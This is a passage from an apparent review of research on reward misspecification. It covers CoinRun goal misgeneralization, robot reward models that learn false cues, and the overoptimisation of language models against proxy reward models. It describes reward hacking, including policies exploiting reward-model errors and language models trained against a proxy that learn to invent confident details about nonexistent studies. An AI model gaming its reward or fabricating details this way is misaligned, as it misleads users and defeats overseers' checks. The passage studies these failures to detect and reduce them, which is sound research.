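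They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels encode the position of the cheese, the swap should change the agent's behaviour only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. They measured the effect at the square where the agent has to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place and 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the policy through the position of the cheese, although the 11% suggests that they encode something else as well.

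Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value, which often made it head for the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing even all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Hilton and colleagues had concluded the same about buzzsaws.

In mazes where it had to choose, this agent went to the cheese 71.4% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close by, so it had not simply swapped one goal for another. This is a reason not to infer from a CoinRun agent's usual behaviour that its network has no working representation of the coin. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, object more generally that attribution gives only correlational evidence, and propose networks whose weights are easier to analyse.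 They demonstrate a causal test, also using a maze agent and its cheese.

### Later evidence from CoinRun

The most relevant later study of CoinRun suggests the opposite of the maze result. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent trained on ordinary levels ask an expert agent which action to take next, hoping it would ask when it came across a coin in an unfamiliar place. Using the agent's uncertainty about its next action to decide when to ask worked worse than asking at random moments. With the uncertainty signal, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin.

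To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins. Each decided when to hand control to the expert. One received the game picture and called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was on the screen and never when there was none. The other received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer and called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin on the screen and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

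That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Hilton and colleagues found their coin direction in an early layer, and later layers may discard what earlier ones detect. The second helper was trained to earn reward, not to find coins, so it may have relied on ledges because they were easier to use. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier on each layer to predict whether a coin is on the screen. Still, the result fits one of Hilton's two possibilities, that the later layers make little use of the coin.

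*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returned to saliency methods and compared five kinds of agent on CoinRun. It trained each for only 1 million steps on 10 levels. Hilton and colleagues could make little sense of most features even with 100 training levels, so the paper contributes little to the question about the coin.

A value function can also be tested with edited inputs, as Michaud and colleagues tested reward models. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) did this with an agent trained for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a survival game. It changed one part of the agent's observation at a time, with everything else fixed, and compared the value estimates with what the game's rules imply. The value of a visible diamond depended on whether the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. The same procedure in CoinRun,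 adding and removing the coin and the end wall separately, would measure how much each contributes to the value estimate without first having to find feature directions.

### Learning both rewards

For CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues instead proposed that an agent could learn two rewards that fit the training data equally well and decide between them later. Theirs is the only study in this group in which an agent learns a reward function rather than a value function.

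ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) is proprietary, and the paper describes it only in outline. The agent first trains on ordinary levels, where it collects examples of situations that did and did not earn a reward. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward, mostly by moving right, and saves the pictures from the first 50 steps. ACE compares these pictures with the earlier examples and produces two candidate reward functions, one that rewards reaching the right-hand end and one that rewards getting the coin.

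The paper places ACE among methods that train several models on the same labelled data and then choose between them. One such method penalises the models for making related predictions on new, unlabelled data. In CoinRun, two reward models that fit the labelled levels must both give a high reward for reaching a coin at the end wall. They can differ only on images where the coin and the wall are apart, so pushing them to differ there tends to separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall.

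A "prudent" agent maximises the average of the two rewards, so it is rewarded for pursuing both goals. Alternatively, a person sees two pictures, each scoring highly under one of the rewards, and picks the one that shows success. This single choice selects the coin reward, and the agent trains with that reward for 100,000 steps on levels where the coin has been moved.

The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the 50,000 test levels, the prudent agent in 65.42%, and the agent with one human choice in 71.70%. Chance variation in the levels accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points in each figure. In one level, the standard agent jumped over the coin and then bounced against the end wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

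The agent improves but still fails to collect the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues do not break down the reasons. The learned reward may be inaccurate, or the agent may head for the coin but die on the way. Training an agent with the true reward on levels with moved coins would have indicated how high the collection rate could go. Giving a standard agent 100,000 extra steps on the new levels, with a reward for going right, would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. The paper also does not report how much results vary between training runs.

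While the ACE algorithm remains secret, other researchers cannot easily check which part of it produces its results. ACE also needs pictures from the new environment to separate the two rewards, and a person can choose the right one only if it is among the candidates. CoinRun had two obvious candidates, and the researchers knew both in advance. Training on the chosen reward lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent, so the policy had little time to learn to exploit any errors in that reward.

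## Benchmarks with misleading features, since 2022

The CoinRun agents learned a false cue even though they trained on the true reward. A reward model can also learn a false cue from its training examples. Tien and colleagues published the first set of benchmark tasks for studying this problem in rewards learned from comparisons. Later benchmarks include false cues by design, and the newest ones test reward models that score videos of robots.

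### Causes and correlates

Tien and colleagues describe the problem with a causal diagram. Some features of a state, x, determine the true reward. Other features, z, don't affect it but may correlate with x, through a shared cause or the way the data was collected. A rater's preference between two trajectories depends on their true rewards and some noise from the rater. The reward model receives x, z and the rater's choice, and it can fit the choices with z as well as with x. In a second version of the diagram, the true reward depends on features u that the reward model never receives.

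The experiments used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a patient's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. The training data came from an expert policy with between 0% and 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. This gave 324 trajectories, and comparing every pair gave 52,326 comparisons, all labelled correctly from the true reward. These comparisons are not independent, since they all reuse the same 324 trajectories. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories.

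| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward | Learned return of the first policy | Learned return of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The robot in Feeding did worse than its success rate of 0.60 suggests. Its true reward, which also counts spilled food and force on the patient, averaged −27, compared with 129 for the policy trained on the true reward.

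To show reward misidentification, Tien and colleagues require high test accuracy and two further conditions. The policy trained on the learned reward must do badly under the true reward, and the learned reward must give that policy a higher return than it gives the policy trained on the true reward. All three tasks meet both conditions. HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, shows why the second is needed. With 52,326 comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a true return of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward gave the first policy 191 and the second 816, so the poor result came from policy training. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward ranked the two policies in the wrong order.

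A faulty reward model can pass this test, because the test compares only two fully trained policies. The model might rank those two correctly and still guide a policy poorly early in training, as McKinney and colleagues suspected of their own HalfCheetah rewards.

### Behind the patient's head

The spoon moved past the patient's face because of a feature that does affect the true reward: the spoon's position relative to the mouth, d, which is negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The relevant part of the true reward is roughly −|d|, but the reward model learned something closer to d. Both give −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, where most of the training data lay. When the spoon is 20 cm behind it, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20.

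A gradient saliency map showed this error. The slope of the learned reward with respect to d was positive almost everywhere along the robot's path, whereas the slope of a correct reward would have changed sign at the mouth.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but it scored a folded, spinning arm far above both. Speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the model had learned a small positive slope for it. If the slope were 0.1 and training speeds stayed below 5, speed would add at most 0.5 to the reward of a step and seldom change a ranking, but an arm spinning at a speed of 200 would gain 20 points per step. Such a slope looks harmless on a saliency map alone, so Tien and colleagues also plotted how widely each feature varied during the policy's behaviour,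 and the two together showed where the high score came from.

### What made the rewards worse

Joint angles and joint speeds have no direct effect on the true reward in Reacher. When Tien and colleagues removed such *distractor features* from the reward model's input, the policies improved almost in proportion to the number removed. This did not help in Feeding, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's relative position, which the reward model needs.

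The problem was even harder to fix in Itch Scratching. The robot has to touch the right spot, move along the skin and avoid pressing too hard, and the reward model's inputs contained enough information to learn this. More data, a larger network and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a robot that scratched. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added a ready-made feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched. They suspect that the network learned simple correlations that always hold instead of a rule in which each feature matters only in combination with others.

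Larger reward models gave steadily better policies only in Feeding with the largest data set. In Reacher, performance first rose with model size, then fell below that of the smallest network. Measured by EPIC distance, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the reward model's training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that the policies visited (0.707 against 0.598), which may explain these results.

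Label noise had a similar effect. One simulated rater chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model and mislabelled about 3% of pairs. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were much worse. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data (EPIC distance 0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on the policies' states (0.164 against 0.130). These differences are small and come from three runs, but they are consistent with the result for network size. In both comparisons, a developer who measured EPIC only on the training data would have chosen the wrong reward model.

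Performance fell most when the reward model lacked features that determine the true reward. In the Feeding task, when the reward model received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With full information it succeeded 97% of the time, far above the 60% in the table, probably because this comparison used a larger reward network. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food, so only the reward model needed that information. In this case, EPIC distance indicated a problem even on the training data (0.684 without the food information, 0.165 with it), but computing it requires the true reward.

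KL divergence doesn't have that drawback. Tien and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish the reward model's training data from the policy's behaviour. Hiding the food raised the estimate from 4.7 to 45.7, but noisy labels lowered it slightly in Reacher with the large data set, from 7.4 to 6.7, and removing the distractors in Feeding raised it from 4.7 to 7.0. A large divergence is a reason to investigate, but the policy's behaviour may also differ from the training data because the policy has found something good.

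Tien and colleagues tried adding a penalty for this divergence to the reward, at several strengths, but performance got worse because the policy could then exploit the classifier's errors as well. In a preliminary test, they also collected new comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, but the reward was still misidentified. Christiano and colleagues had much better results with continued feedback, and nobody seems to have established why the results differ.

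### Ripples in a glass of water

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark of six small gridworld tasks with three kinds of false cue. These cues were built in deliberately, whereas Tien and colleagues had to find out afterwards which cues their reward models had used.

The first kind is an irrelevant extra observation. The agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Recorded agents mostly walk straight to the goal and stop there, so in the recordings, still water is a good sign that the agent has reached the goal. But the water also settles when an agent stops anywhere else. Three tasks use this cue: an empty room, a room with obstacles that appear at random, and a room with a strip of lava. The obstacles make the cue less reliable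 because they sometimes block the recorded agents and force them to stop before they reach the goal.

The other cues are position and colour. In training, the goal in Lava-Position is usually in one particular cell, the correct door in Go to Door is usually in the upper wall, and the key in Fetch is usually yellow. Each of these arrangements has a 90% probability, and the test environment breaks the pattern.

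Chen and colleagues also propose a way to choose which comparisons to ask for. Their reward model keeps a probability distribution over its weights, so they can draw ten versions of it that all fit the answers so far. Suppose half of these versions reward reaching the goal and the other half reward still water. All ten would give a high reward to an agent that stops at the goal, but only the second half would give one to an agent that stops in a corner. The method looks for recordings like the one of the agent in the corner, because ranking them would reveal the most about the weights.

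It then finds the recording's place in an ordered list by comparing it with recordings already there. Each answer also determines the order of other pairs, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Sorting 30 recordings by repeated halving takes at most 119 comparisons and gives the order of all 435 pairs. Chen and colleagues gave their method and the standard one the same number of comparisons, 300 on the easier tasks and 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door. They then trained policies on the finished rewards. The table shows the average true return and standard deviation over five runs.

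| Task | False cue | Standard method | Ranking method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Still water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Still water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Go to Door | Position | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Fetch | Colour | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |

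The standard method has large standard deviations because some runs went well while in others the reward model learned the false cue. The statistical support for the ranking method is weak. Only one of the six tasks, Lava-Position, reaches the usual threshold of 0.05, and testing six tasks raises the probability of getting at least one low p-value by chance. In a separate comparison over 25 runs, the ranking method failed twice and the standard method six times (p = 0.08). The version that chose informative pairs but did not rank them also failed six times, which suggests that the ranking matters, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

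More data also helped. The standard method still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons, but with 1,500 it became about as consistent as the ranking method. More data could not have helped in the earlier example of facts and citations, because the two features were always equal. The Confusing Minigrid recordings include a few cases that separate the cue from the goal, so the problem is to find them or collect enough of them. Without any such cases, the ranking method would have no useful comparisons to select, because it only chooses among existing recordings.

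### Which part changes

Nobody planted the signed distance or the link between speed and reward in the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, so these tasks show that false cues arise in ordinary data. But several things go wrong in them at once, and saliency maps only suggest which cue caused the failures. In Confusing Minigrid, the false cue is known in advance, and training a standard method on the simplest tasks takes about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. However, its cues are artificial. The cause of failure is also harder to identify when every method does badly, as in Go to Door, because Chen and colleagues do not report whether the learned reward ranks the bad policy above a good one.

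The tasks also differ in what changes after the reward model is trained. In the water tasks and the three robot tasks, the environment stays the same and the policy alone produces the unfamiliar behaviour. The position and colour tasks also change the environment, as the CoinRun tests did by moving the coin. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts of the interaction that may change: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and the reward. In published benchmarks and the paper's own gridworld experiments, the ranking of methods depended on which part had changed. The paper's experiments concern policies, not reward models, but similar caution applies to reward models, since good results with a key of a new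 colour do not establish that a reward model would cope with a new camera angle or a slippery floor.

### Swapping the colours of two cubes

Robot benchmarks from 2026 use larger networks and camera images, but some rely on the same kind of misleading feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated robot that has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always has the same colour, and the test swaps the colours.

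A reward model trained on images of the picking task ordered 83% of pairs correctly before the swap and 17% after it. For pulling, accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. Accuracy far below 50% means that the model had learned the colour and was systematically choosing the wrong cube. With numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, accuracy fell from 98% to 54% for picking but only from 100% to 99% for pushing.

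Hwang and colleagues' remedy is to record a reason with each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the reward model turns the trajectory into a vector φ. The part of φ that lies along ψ is

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

Training requires this part to explain the preference. The stricter version of the method also penalises any reward difference between the two trajectories that comes from the rest of φ. In effect, the designer chooses in advance which feature direction the reward model must use.

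Part of the method's gain came from the training data. When Hwang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on images for each task, accuracy after the swap averaged about 32% over the four tasks. Training a single model on all four without reasons raised this to about 70%, probably because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so colour no longer predicted the answer. Adding reasons raised it to about 98%. A program generated these reasons, which were always right, whereas people's reasons would be vaguer and sometimes wrong.

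### Grading videos of robots

Developers increasingly use *vision-language models*, which process images and text, to grade robots from a video and a written instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of these models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of real robot. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained for the purpose, was off by 0.67 points on average.

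GPT-5's error averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.28 on one collection of videos to 1.37 on another. Error also depended on the training data. Most recordings of robots show only successes, so Lee and colleagues created artificial failures by pairing videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short. Training without these raised the error of their 4-billion-parameter model from 0.85 to 1.45 on the whole benchmark. The error stayed at about 0.80 on videos from the one source that already contained natural failures, so testing on that source alone would not have revealed the increase.

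Lee and colleagues also report a result that seems to conflict with the findings of Tien and colleagues. On three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes correlated strongly (r = 0.83) with the performance of policies trained on it. Two differences between the studies probably explain this. The reward models that Lee and colleagues tested ranged from untrained to fully trained, while Tien and colleagues found that accuracy was a poor guide among models that were all very accurate, such as 98.5% against 99.5%. Lee and colleagues also started with policies that were already competent. Training only steered these policies among behaviours they could already produce, so they had little chance of reaching anything like a spinning arm.

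The same training method worked on a real robot. The success rate for moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50% with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 75% when a person gave the rewards. For opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% with human rewards. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

Low accuracy can also mislead. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on simulated tasks that included opening a drawer, then tested it on closing one. Accuracy dropped from 93% to 51%, close to chance. But the true reward for closing the drawer is nearly always either zero or the maximum, while the learned reward rises gradually, so much of the disagreement was over tiny differences in unsuccessful behaviour. On expert trajectories, the two rankings still agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Krack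 and colleagues trained policies on a true success signal and added the learned reward only as potential-based shaping, so its errors cannot change which policy is best if the images show everything relevant.

Policies that start from random behaviour are a harder test. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), Schroeder, Weng and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks using only rewards from vision-language models, and compared each reward model's estimate of progress with the robot's true progress. A high estimate with low true progress indicates that the policy is exploiting the reward model. If both are low, the reward is probably too flat or noisy to learn from. With GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the failures were mostly exploitation, and policies reached a 50% success rate on seven and five tasks respectively. With Schroeder and colleagues' own reward model, policies reached that rate on 24 tasks,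 and failures more often involved low estimates and low true progress. When they trained a version only on videos of experts, exploitation became much more common, because the model gave high rewards to scenes that only looked close to the goal. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case in a simulated assembly task, where the predicted reward rose throughout training but the robot never succeeded.

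### Opening the wrong drawer

Training with a reward model can increase true success even if the model also rewards a false cue. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer to grade its attempts. Training raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot failed at the task and opened the upper drawer, from 14% to 25%. Training on the true outcome instead raised success by about 14 percentage points and left these wrong-drawer failures nearly unchanged.

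Robometer's accuracy had looked good beforehand. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts made up just 17% of the failures, and most of the rest were attempts in which the robot achieved little, which are easy to score:

0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% ≈ 85%

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The new probability of an outcome is proportional to

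old probability × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose every attempt gets the average score of its group and β is 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, close to what happened. Robometer did not have to rank the wrong drawer above the right one. Wrong-drawer failures became more common because they scored above the average attempt.

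This gives developers a check to run before training. They let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes and see whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. Luo and colleagues tried it on a second task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer generally gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. They predicted that training would favour the decoy in only one of three set-ups. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that set-up and disappeared in the other two. The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues had made the prediction in advance.

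They also found a way to repair the score. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction does not mention to its starting position and renders the scene again. Robometer then scores the new images, so an open upper drawer earns nothing. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 2 points. On a physical robot, policies trained in simulation on the original score opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 11% for those trained on the repaired score.

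The repair requires a simulator during training. The check requires somebody to know which failures to label, and it covers only failures that the initial policy produces. It would probably have missed the spinning arm in Reacher, because the fast spinning appeared only once training had begun to reward it.

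## Optimising language models against a reward model, since 2022

Most of the robot studies judged a reward model by the final trained policy. With language models, researchers can also record the true reward during optimisation and see where it starts to fall. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the first systematic measurements of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work uses some version of their method.

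### A large reward model in place of people

A precise curve requires far more human judgements than anyone could afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's earlier work on the instruction-following model InstructGPT. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a language model against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

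This design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. All the models were variants of GPT-3, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

Gao and colleagues compared two ways to optimise. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. *Best-of-n sampling* leaves the weights alone: the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy depends only on n:

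KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2. (Strictly, the formula is an upper limit, because ties and repeated answers reduce the divergence.)

### Two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold score over the original policy. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

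The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how much of the rise is lost later. Both must be fitted separately for each method and proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, best-of-64 has d = 1.78 and a gain of 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, or about best-of-147. At best-of-60,000, d is 3.16 and the gain is only 0.66, a third less than at best-of-64.

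Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. They found the reinforcement learning formula by trying several, and it cannot be right very close to d = 0 because its slope is infinite at that point.

The gold score took much more KL divergence to reach its peak, and to fall from it, under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling. A given KL divergence therefore corresponds to different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

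Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so a larger proxy mainly reduced the later loss in gold score. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

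Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as early stopping would have. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

They expected the fall to come mainly from out-of-distribution errors. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They did not test this explanation, but as shown earlier, independent normal errors cannot cause a fall.

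### The same shape without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. The best-known method is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which Luo and colleagues used to explain the wrong-drawer failures, and solves it for the reward. If w is the weight of the penalty, this gives

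reward = w · log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels. The language model then acts as its own reward model, and it does not have to generate new answers during training.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models of three sizes to write summaries, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty weights. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for that exact formula. With weak penalties, performance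 often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

These methods never use a fixed reward model to score unfamiliar answers, so the fall needs a different explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave the problem under-constrained. The DPO loss depends only on how the chosen answer's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. If training halves the chosen answer's probability and cuts the rejected one's to a tenth, the loss improves, but the lost probability must go to other answers, which may not have been compared. Some drop in the chosen answers' probability seems to be necessary for improvement, since win rates at first rose as those answers became less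 likely. The implied reward's accuracy on comparisons was again a poor guide, with no clear relationship to the win rate among models of the same size.

### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of dataset size. In September 2026, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

Their theory treats optimisation as a selection task. There are many possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of their rewards or of the prompt to come. The starting policy picks a suitable answer without any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons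 in any way, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. Its expected gain then satisfies

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Optimisation and data each impose a ceiling, and the lower one applies.

The proof is short. Let R be the true reward of the answer that the policy picks, and t any positive number. A standard inequality states that the average of a quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Aouad and colleagues set f = t(R − μ). Under the starting policy, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, because R is normal. Therefore

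t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The ceiling from the data starts with a count. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so picking one earns only μ on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the largest value of R − μ among compared answers that suit the prompt (or zero if none is positive). On average, at most 2pM compared answers are suitable. Since the exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials,

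average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms gives the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, because t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ). The same choice of t completes the proof.

Suppose one answer in a thousand suits a given prompt, so p = 0.001. With M = 300,000 comparisons, 2pM is 600 and the gain is at most σ√(2 log 601), or about 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise this maximum only to about 4.2σ. With the smaller data set, the maximum stops rising once the KL divergence reaches 6.4, which is about the divergence of best-of-1,600 sampling. Nobody knows p for real prompts, but once pM is large, ten times as much data raises this divergence threshold by log 10, or about 2.3, whatever the value of p.

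Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large K and M, a policy can achieve at least about 1/√2 of the bound. The policy takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. The guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, so with p = 0.001 it applies only from 8 million comparisons.

### The assumptions behind the ceiling

The limit from the data depends mostly on the assumption that the rewards of different answers are independent, so learning that one answer is good provides no information about answers outside the comparisons. Real reward models are useful because they do generalise to such answers. If the true reward depended on only a few known features, enough comparisons could determine it for every answer, and the number of compared answers would no longer limit the gain. The assumption of a normal distribution also matters, because with heavier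 tails a policy could gain far more from the same KL divergence. The theorem also assumes that the comparisons are fixed in advance, which rules out collecting labels on the policy's latest answers.

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem predicts that the gold score of a policy that used the comparisons perfectly would level off at the ceiling rather than fall. The gold score falls when a real proxy assigns high scores that the data do not justify.

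The experiments fit the predicted dependence on data surprisingly well. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, varying the number of prompts and keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gain in gold score. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this gain across ten data sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

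A line in log M explained 99.0%, so this result is only weak evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so the two curves are almost indistinguishable. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the two larger proxies. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits became slightly worse, and log M fitted marginally better than the square root for the smallest proxy.

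The gold scores were not exactly normal for the four prompts checked, so the pattern doesn't seem to require exact normality. But each fit had two free coefficients, so the experiments tested the shape of the curve and not the numerical ceiling. They also only selected and reweighted existing answers, without training a policy or using human preferences. There is good evidence that returns from more data diminish quickly in this setting, but much weaker evidence that independent rewards are the reason.

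### What a KL penalty leaves unchanged

According to Lambert, a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy is still the most common safeguard and is used in most training with human feedback as of 2026. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and proxy reward models with 1 to 2 billion parameters under such a penalty, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

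Training the proxies on more comparisons reduced this share. With best-of-64 sampling, it was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

A stable average can hide large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked each language model factual questions and questions about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. The table compares the models before and after they were trained against proxies built from Qwen and Llama, two families of open language models.

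| Language model | Proxy used in training | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to answers with confident details, and language models trained on it learned to invent such details. Language models trained on the Llama proxy learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The two proxies had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 79.8%, so this difference could not have been predicted from their accuracy.

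### Ensembles and shared errors

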